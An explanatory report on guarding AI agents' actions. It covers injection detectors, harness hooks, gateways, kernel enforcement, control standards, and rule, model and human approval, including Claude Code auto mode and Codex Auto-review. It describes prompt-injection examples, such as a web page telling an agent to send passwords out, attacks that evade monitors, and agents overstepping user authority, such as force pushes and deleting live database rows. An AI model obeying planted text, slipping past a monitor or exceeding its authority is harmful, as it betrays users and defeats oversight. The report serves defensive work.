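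High recall on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a detector will stop an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks, including detectors, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Filters cope poorly with the social engineering that OpenAI describes, because an email that politely announces new bank details may contain no suspicious phrase.

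A company can test its own set-up safely. The Tencent framework hides a harmless instruction in a document, such as to end the reply with a code word, and asks the agent to summarise the document. If the code word appears, the agent followed the planted text. Running the same test on the office assistant, with a few dozen real invoices mixed in, would measure missed injections and false alarms on the company's own mail.

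## Where can an agent's action be stopped?

Scanning misses some malicious extensions and planted instructions, so a security layer also needs a check that can block the actions they lead to. Security engineers call the ideal form of this check a reference monitor. Every relevant action has to pass through it, the program it controls must not be able to alter or disable it, and it has to be small enough for people to verify that it works.

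Agents make each requirement hard to meet. An agent with a shell can delete a file in many ways, and a check on the "delete file" tool covers only one of them. If the agent can edit the harness's settings, it may be able to disable the check. Nobody can verify a language model the way engineers can verify a short piece of fixed code.

A company can check an agent's actions in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. The location determines what information is available for the decision, regardless of whether a rule, a model or a person makes it.

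### One script, three views

Suppose the office assistant matches the Friday invoices to purchase orders by running a script, match.py. A hook in the harness has access to the tool call with the command "run match.py", the bookkeeper's request and the emails the assistant has read, so it can determine that matching invoices fits the task. It cannot observe what the script does once it starts. A checker could read the script first, but the script's behaviour may depend on other files or on data it downloads.

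The operating system detects match.py opening the invoice folder and the ledger, then a file that holds the bank token, and then connecting to an internet address. These steps are legitimate if the script is supposed to fetch bank statements, but the operating system has no record of what the bookkeeper asked for.

If the script connects directly to the internet, a gateway can't inspect what it does. But when the assistant later pays an invoice through the bank's MCP server, a gateway in front of that server can read the payee and the amount. At the operating system level, the payment usually appears only as an encrypted connection.

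| Place | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Tool calls and arguments, the user's request, the conversation | What a script does after it starts, and calls made outside the harness |
| Gateway | Calls and results that pass through it, from any harness | Local files and commands, direct connections, and the conversation unless the harness sends it |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those of scripts | The user's purpose, and changes inside a remote service |

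### Hooks in the harness

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a check that runs before each tool call. It attaches to the software library through which an agent talks to its model, and adding it takes two lines of code. When the model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS holds the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server works in three stages:

1. It collects every piece of text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If it has to cut the collection short, it marks the call as suspicious.
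2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, references to password files and leaks of personal data. The content of the arguments outweighs the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding label does not lower the risk rating.
3. It checks the call against the company's own policies, which define what valid arguments look like.

The server then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. While a call is on hold, the agent can't run tools or query its model.

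AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in testing. The attacks came from published lists of known techniques, which its patterns are designed to match, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition. An agent that writes many such queries would trip the check repeatedly unless the company made an exception for that tool, while other agents might never trip it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

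AEGIS does not cover calls that bypass its library, and it trusts its own component inside the agent's program. Other hooks similarly rely on the harness to call them and follow their answers.

That reliance is a weakness because harnesses have many security flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of them, including 12 critical and 134 high-severity flaws. The team sorted the weaknesses into five classes:

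- **Prompt handling:** untrusted text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were a trusted instruction.
- **Tool and skill execution:** the harness passes unsafe input to a shell, a file path or a skill loader.
- **Permission and isolation:** a tool can reach files or programs outside its intended limits.
- **Network and communication:** the harness contacts an address it should not, or writes secrets into a log.
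- **Authentication and authorisation:** the harness does not check whether a caller may do what it asks.

The most common flaw, with 77 advisories, was an authorisation check that a caller could bypass. Ten advisories concerned things that could change after being checked but before being used. Zhang and colleagues also describe permission checks that run only after the action has taken effect, so even a hook with the right policy cannot stop it. Because every part of such a harness runs with the user's full privileges, no internal barrier contains a fault in one component.

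Ordinary code-checking tools find few of these flaws. On 217 advisories set aside for testing, Semgrep's standard rules detected 21.7% and CodeQL's detected 13.8%. Adding rules written for agent harnesses raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. However, the test counted any warning in a file changed by the fix as a detection, which favours rules that produce many warnings. On OpenClaw's live code, the two enlarged rule sets produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The team inspected 50 of these, and only 6 (12%) matched the weakness that the rule described. The rules can help an auditor decide where to look, but they produce too many false alarms for automatic blocking.

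The audit covered only OpenClaw. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives lower counts for other projects, including 57 advisories for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code. These counts also depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities and what developers choose to publish, so a lower count does not necessarily mean a safer product.

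### Gateways in front of tools

A gateway is a separate server that receives an agent's tool calls and forwards the ones it approves. It works best when the agent has no other route to the tool. If only the gateway holds the bank token, even a hijacked assistant cannot make a payment without passing the gateway's check. A malicious plugin in the harness could still change what the assistant sends, but not the gateway's rules.

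The drawback of a gateway is that it lacks context. Geordie AI's *agent lifecycle hooks* places gateways at the outer boundary of an agent's work, where they receive little information about what shaped a decision or why the agent chose one tool over another. The company sells agent security, but the point follows from where a gateway sits. The harness can send some context. For example, Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* documents a request format for its tool and MCP gateways in which each tool call includes the agent's stated reason and, optionally, the user's identity. A stated reason is weak evidence, since an agent that has followed a planted instruction may give a plausible one. The bookkeeper's original message would be more useful to the gateway.

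### Enforcement in the operating system

A sandbox can enforce a list of allowed files and addresses. But many of the instructions people give agents are about the order of actions or how data moves, and such a list cannot express them.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how common such instructions are. They examined 64 popular software projects that contain instruction files for coding agents, and split the files into 2,116 statements. Language models labelled the statements and people checked a sample of 100. About 64% of the statements were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. Of these 1,361 policies:

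- 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style.
- 38% required inspecting what a file contains, such as a rule about how to write code.
- 29% concerned a single event that the operating system can see, such as "Never push to main directly."
- 16% depended on several events, such as running the tests before committing a change.

The operating system could therefore enforce about 45% of the policies, but most still needed interpretation first. Only 26% of the policies about file contents or system events named every command and path a checker would need. For example, "Run the full test suite" cannot become a rule until someone finds out which command runs the project's tests.

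In ActPlane, an agent does this translation and the operating system enforces the result. The agent reads the instruction and the project, then writes a rule in a small language. A typical rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the code last changed. ActPlane loads the rules into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's system calls.

ActPlane follows data much as SkillDetonate does in its sandbox. If match.py reads the bank token, the kernel labels the running script, every file it then writes and every program it starts. When a labelled program tries to connect to a forbidden address, an ActPlane rule can block the connection before it happens. Other rules end the program just after the forbidden operation, or only notify the agent.

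An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones. In ActPlane, any rule loaded before the agent starts is therefore binding. The agent can add restrictions later but can't remove inherited ones. Only the binding rules protect against a hijacked agent, while rules the agent writes help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes.

This design comes close to a reference monitor. It checks every event that reaches its hooks in the kernel, the agent cannot change the binding rules, and the enforcement engine has about 1,800 lines of code. But it depends on the far larger Linux kernel, and its threat model excludes attackers who compromise the kernel. Rules that match a program by name can also miss other programs that do the same thing.

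The team tested enforcement with 190 recorded stretches of coding work, based on 38 rules. In 114 of these stretches, the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call or indirectly, for example through a script. In the other 76, it complied. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent went on to comply.

| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant cases wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
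| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern rules on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The systems performed about equally on direct violations. ActPlane's lead came mainly from indirect violations, which made up two thirds of the total by design, so that lead would be smaller for an agent that rarely runs scripts.

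Explanations mattered as much as detection. Without them, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations (75% against 77%), but the agent complied after only 31% of detections, compared with 98% when it received a message such as "run the tests first". The explanations probably also made mistaken blocks more likely to stop legitimate work, because an agent that receives an unexplained error may try again and finish the job. Almost all of ActPlane's false alarms came from rules that were broader than the policy behind them.

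A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that call for unsafe actions, such as tampering with financial records. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those cases (74%). It missed harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside remote services. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A language model wrote ActPlane's rules from each task's description, which named or implied the unsafe action. A prompt injection arrives later, in text that the rule writer has not seen, so the 74% does not apply to injections.

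ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules active. The slowdown stayed below 8.4% on a much heavier job, compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules.

### Two standards with similar names

A company that wants the same check in several harnesses currently has to connect it to each one separately. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, attaches one guard script to at least six harnesses. In OpenCode, a plugin blocks a command by raising an error. To block a command in Kiro, the script has to exit with code 2, and in Antigravity it has to print a "deny" decision in a set format.

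The OWASP Agent Control Standard aims to replace these arrangements with a common one. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, describes its three parts on behalf of Pillar Security, one of the founding contributors:

- **Instrument** defines the hooks. They fire when a session starts or ends, when a user message arrives, and when the agent calls a tool, reads or writes memory, retrieves knowledge, starts another agent or responds. At each hook, the harness sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which may be an ordinary rules engine.
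- **Trace** records each decision in formats that security-monitoring systems already read, so that investigators can use it as evidence.
- **Inspect** keeps an agent bill of materials, an inventory of the models, tools, extensions and data sources an agent uses, and updates it as the agent runs. A company can later match it against security advisories.

Sources differ on the possible verdicts. Fogel lists permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. The launch announcement, reprinted in 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, lists only allow, deny and modify. Joch gives the same three verdicts for OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a closely related project with the same three parts. A "modify" verdict lets the work continue in a safer form, such as by limiting a database query to 100 rows.

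The Agent Control Standard was published as version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, and OWASP announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. The standard is still mostly a set of definitions. The roadmap in a copy of its code repository plans a sample Guardian Agent for version 1. An agent that supports deny and modify comes only in version 3, along with changes to let the Model Context Protocol carry those verdicts. Pillar says it is adopting the standard across its platform, but Pillar is a founding contributor, so its commitment is weak evidence of wider use.

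Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project that already includes a working decision engine. A developer writes a manifest, a file that assigns policies to any of eight points, from the agent's start to its shutdown. At each point the harness submits the action and its context, and the engine returns allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders. The manifest attaches that policy to the point before a tool call, and the engine denies a message to an external address. The same manifest works in Python and Node programs.

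The engine keeps no memory between decisions. Microsoft's announcement describes a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A policy can make that distinction only if the harness reports that the agent read the document. The harness also has to carry out the engine's decision, so any weakness in the harness also weakens the protection the engine provides.

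| | OWASP Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | A common way for harnesses to expose hooks, traces and inventories | A common way to evaluate policies and return verdicts |
| Published version | 0.1.0 | Public preview, with 0.3.1-beta in the example manifest |
| Evidence of adoption | Commitments from security vendors | Part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, with endorsements from CrewAI, IBM, KPMG and others |

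KPMG and the network company Aviatrix say they used Microsoft's specification in a private preview. That is stronger evidence of use than the OWASP standard has, but it doesn't establish how many working agents depend on Microsoft's specification. Microsoft warns that details may change before general release, so a company adopting either one now should expect to rewrite some of its connections.

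### When the checker fails

If a checker crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long, the harness must either run the action unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Failing open lets the agent keep working, but it gives an attacker a reason to overload the checker. The harness should fail closed for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Microsoft's engine is designed to return "deny" after any internal error, with a reason code reserved for errors. If a policy escalates an action to a person but no approval system is available, the harness must block the action. Neither rule applies if the harness never reaches the engine, so the harness also needs its own time limit and a default decision for when it gets no answer. Some harnesses block a call only on an explicit signal, such as exit code 2 in Kiro, so a hook script that crashes before sending the signal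 may let the call through. A team can test for this by deliberately crashing its own checker and seeing whether the harness blocks the call.

The disruption from blocking by default depends on how often the checker fails. If 1 check in 1,000 times out, a task of 100 calls has about a 10% chance of being interrupted. One retry prevents most interruptions if the failures are brief and unrelated, but it doesn't help during an outage, when every agent behind the same checker stops. Time limits for automated checks can be short. AEGIS answered 99% of calls within 23 milliseconds, so a one-second limit would rarely cut off a working check. Human reviewers need longer. AEGIS waits up to five minutes for them, which is too short if the reviewer is at lunch.

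A company can reduce the disruption by failing open for actions that do little harm, such as reading a public web page, and logging each one. Failing open for reads of private data may be tolerable while the checks on outgoing messages and connections still work, but a single outage could disable those checks too.

The refusal should also distinguish an unavailable checker from a forbidden action, so that the agent waits instead of looking for another way to do the job. If the checker fails after the assistant has paid three of five invoices, blocking the next call may leave the ledger without a record of those payments. The harness can lower that risk by confirming that the checker is running before the first payment and recording each payment in the ledger before starting the next.

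## Should a rule, a model or a person approve actions?

A rule, a model or a person has to decide what happens to each action, wherever a company places its gate. Suppose the office assistant tries to pay 1,840 euros into an account the company has never paid before. A fixed rule could require the bookkeeper's approval for every payment to a new account. A second language model could compare the payment with the bookkeeper's request. Or the harness could ask the bookkeeper to approve every payment, whether or not the account is new.

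### What rules can settle

A rule produces the same decision every time. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a type of tool call, deny it or require the user's approval. The program, not the model, enforces these rules, as Anthropic's documentation explains, so they still hold if a planted email misleads the model. Rules also work instantly, and an auditor can read them before anything goes wrong.

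The main drawback of rules is that many sensible limits can't be written as one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measured how many of the security instructions that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, matched one of the program's built-in controls. An automated count found that 16.6% did. Human annotators confirmed only about 35% of the matches in a sample, which suggests a true share of around 6%. "Never commit secrets" is a typical instruction with no match, because no permission pattern inspects a file's contents.

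Rules also match the wording of a command rather than its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule for "git push" misses a push that the agent writes in another way, and that a narrow "allow" rule can let through a command with a destructive argument.

Then there is the question of who writes the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

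- **Person:** the participant approved or denied every action.
- **Model, then person:** a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **The participant's own rules:** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data).

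The first group, who reviewed every action, blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The second group blocked 53.9%, and the third, who wrote rules, blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers' blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The difference between the rule-writers and the second group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

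The rule-writers did badly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which meant deciding case by case during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

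This is weak evidence against rules that an administrator writes carefully. The participants had no real money at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Some of the overreach was also harmless. In the first group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

The second group's result also provides little evidence about models, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, and people approved 46% of them.

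### Why people miss dangerous actions

A person has the authority to accept a risk, which software has only if someone delegates it. People also know things that aren't in the prompt and can find out more, for instance by phoning a supplier.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer an agent's permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Rules handle these judgements worst. But how closely the practitioners checked requests also depended on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent.

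People pay less attention to approval prompts when they see them often, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections must have been about quality and not safety. Still, people do seem to read a proposal when it comes before the work starts and describes what will happen.

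A permission prompt often doesn't describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command, such as one to run a set-up script, but not its effect on the files. (A few reports involved both.)

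The usual alternative has been to let a model decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It found that in the commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts was often a model reviewer, over which users might have little or no control.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's version of that reviewer. It appeared in March 2026, and by November Anthropic's documentation listed it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. It sorts actions into three tiers:

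1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review. The user's rules apply here too, except that auto mode suspends "allow" rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Certain protected files are an exception.
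3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to a classifier, which is a second language model that allows or blocks each one.

Part of the classifier's instructions is fixed and explains how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. An organisation can edit the rest, which lists trusted systems, forbidden actions and exceptions.

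Some prohibitions are absolute, including one on sending data to untrusted destinations. Others don't apply if the user has asked for exactly that action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

The classifier can also enforce limits that the user states in conversation instead of writing as rules. If the user says "don't push", it blocks later pushes. But it finds that limit by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the limit can disappear if the harness shortens the conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

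### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second runs only if the first flags an action. It rereads the same material and reasons through the decision step by step. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs on only a small share of them.

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

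| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags, and it can release them. This can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it can add misses by releasing actions that were rightly flagged. On the real traffic, the second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40. On the synthetic attempts, it released 39 that the first stage had caught.

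If 10 in 100,000 calls are harmful overeager actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks and let through roughly one more dangerous action. That seems worth it for routine coding. For an agent that handles payments, a company might prefer to use only the first stage and accept the interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Most of the classifier's known errors therefore come from interpreting requests, which is also the main reason to use a model.

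### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Auto mode removes the tool results and everything the agent has written to explain itself.

The classifier has to judge the action itself, without the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. An overeager agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a file was certainly its own.

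The tool results go because that is where prompt injections enter. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to some address "for validation". The classifier never reads the page, and it doesn't need to, because the user did not ask for anyone to receive the passwords. (The injection probe still scans the results before the agent reads them.)

When Anthropic also let the classifier read the explanations and results, it did worse on the overeager actions. With only the tool calls to read, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

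The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. This would be a serious gap for the office assistant. When the bookkeeper asks it to pay the week's invoices, the account numbers are in the invoices. A classifier of this kind would not read them, so it couldn't distinguish a payment to the supplier from a payment to a fraudster.

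The harness can fill such gaps with facts it collects itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and tells the classifier. A payment system could similarly supply the account number on file for each supplier.

Delegation creates a similar problem. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's conversation, so anything the first agent asks for appears authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the handover, when it can still compare it with the user's original request.

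### Auto mode against human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between auto mode and people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. (Approving it did nothing.)

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

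Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers had blocked only 6 of those. Having a tired person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain a gap this large. It is less clear how well the study represents ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own code, knew that someone was evaluating them and had nothing to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocks more commands of every kind will catch more of the dangerous ones.

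Participants in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions when asked about each one, which suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. They answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language and many about money or privacy. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the number and wording of the prompts probably both matter a great deal.

Anthropic's second comparison used real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The users had agreed to the use of their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

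This avoids the artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's share would fall without any gain in safety.

**Apollo Research.** Anthropic also paid outside companies to test the classifier. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the ones that succeeded. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to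 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more useful because it suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

**Trajectory Labs** tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the same models without auto mode or any other safeguard had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, the test provides almost no evidence about what the classifier adds. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.

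An independent test in April had produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests about managing servers and software. The goal of each request was clear, but the user had not specified how far the agent should go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason is that 37% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

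Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. It fits Anthropic's finding that its own misses mostly involved the extent of the user's consent. Anthropic has changed both the classifier's model and its rules since April, so the exact rates are out of date. Nobody has published a repeat of the test on the current version.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, as Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a working attack outside the test set. Both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox.

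On this evidence, auto mode is very likely safer than a person who clicks through prompts, and far safer than no check at all. It has not been shown to match a careful reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't say that it does. The company still tells users to review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without approval. It has to request approval to do anything beyond that, such as access the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user.

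*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713. After the 7 denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

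Auto-review reads more than auto mode's classifier does. It receives tool results and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. A reviewer like this could read the invoice and compare the account number with an older one, but any hostile text in the invoice would then reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

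| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions that no rule settles, except reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, most tool calls, standing instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
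| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | About 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |

The error rates in the table don't show which product is safer, because OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. OpenAI also measured false alarms against requests that users had approved. Some of those users presumably had approval fatigue, so a few of the "false alarms" may have been correct.

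Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving malicious code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. The figure fell to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering, mostly because Auto-review rated some of the added cases as not serious enough to block. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with those ratings.

The Trajectory Labs test also included Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a drop of about 70%. The Codex results are therefore better evidence that such a safeguard works than the Claude results are, but they don't show how much of the drop came from the reviewer and how much from the sandbox. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

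OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make its requests look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not sent to the reviewer.

### Which actions suit which approver

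OpenAI runs Codex internally on the principle that everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. For the office assistant, that could work out as follows:

| Action | Approver | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox, open an invoice | Rule (allow) | Routine, and changes nothing |
| Change the assistant's own permissions | Rule (deny) | No invoice task requires it |
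| Pay an account already on file, within a limit and matching a purchase order | Rule (allow) | Software can check every condition exactly |
| Reorganise files on a drive that keeps old versions | Model | Depends on what the user meant, and mistakes are reversible |
| Email a known supplier about a missing invoice | Model | Depends on the content, which a rule cannot judge |
| Pay a new or changed account | Person, whenever a rule detects one | Hard to reverse, and the bookkeeper can phone the supplier |

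A rule should decide wherever the right answer is the same in every context. Models suit the large middle group, where the answer depends on the request and a mistake is affordable. That leaves people with the few decisions that are hard to undo or need knowledge from outside the system. (Policies that a system writes for a single task can move some of the middle group over to rules.)

Claude Code applies "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier runs, so a classifier error cannot override them. Limits written into the classifier's instructions give an organisation weaker protection, because an individual developer can add an exception that overrides all but the absolute prohibitions.

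People will only read prompts that are rare and clear. The assistant could send the bookkeeper one list of the week's unusual payments, with the old and new account numbers side by side and a note on whether the bank can recall the money. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing in this way whether an action can be reversed, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Yan suggests that the system could respond to repeated approvals by proposing a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, for the user to confirm.

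A company can test whether its staff still read approval prompts by using the method from Anthropic's study. It occasionally replaces a routine request with an obviously dangerous one that does nothing if approved, and counts how many people reject it.

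## How is an action checked against the user's intent?

A rule written in advance has to cover every task the agent might get, so it is often too loose for one task and too strict for another. The office assistant must be able to send payments because the bookkeeper needs them sent on Fridays. But a standing rule that allows payments also allows them on Monday, when the bookkeeper has only asked for a mailbox summary. An intent policy is narrower because it specifies, in a form that software can check, which actions fit the current task.

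Checking an action against intent involves three questions, and an action can pass two of them and fail the other:

| Question | What the action is compared with | An action that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permitted? | The agent's standing permissions | A genuine invoice payment above the bank's daily limit |
| Does it serve this request? | What the user has just asked for | A change to a supplier's bank details when the bookkeeper asked only for payments |
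| Does it fit the agent's purpose? | The job the company deployed the agent to do | Paying an employee's phone bill because the employee asked |

The request check compares an action with the user's words. The purpose check compares it with the company's instructions, since the user may be mistaken or hostile. An assistant used only by the bookkeeper mainly needs the request check, while one that takes messages from the public needs both.

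### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Suppose a user tells a banking assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The assistant needs a tool that lists transactions and a tool that sends money. An allowlist would permit those two tools and block the rest, such as email. But a hijacked assistant could still send any amount to any account, which is the main danger. The policy can't limit payments to the right recipient in advance, because nobody has looked up who that is yet.

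Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, solve this with a policy whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done and read. Their system, built mostly at Google, works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It sees no emails, web pages or other tool results, so text planted there cannot influence the policy.
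2. The model writes a pattern of permitted tool calls, with short Python checks on their arguments. It then reviews its own draft against a checklist, for example to see whether the policy permits the read-only tools the task needs.
3. Sapien turns the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by permitted steps. Each state records how far the task has got.
4. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code looks for a permitted step from the current state and runs the checks on the arguments. If the call passes, it runs, and Sapien stores the result for use in later checks.
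5. If the call fails, the agent receives a refusal that names the failed check, and it can try something else.

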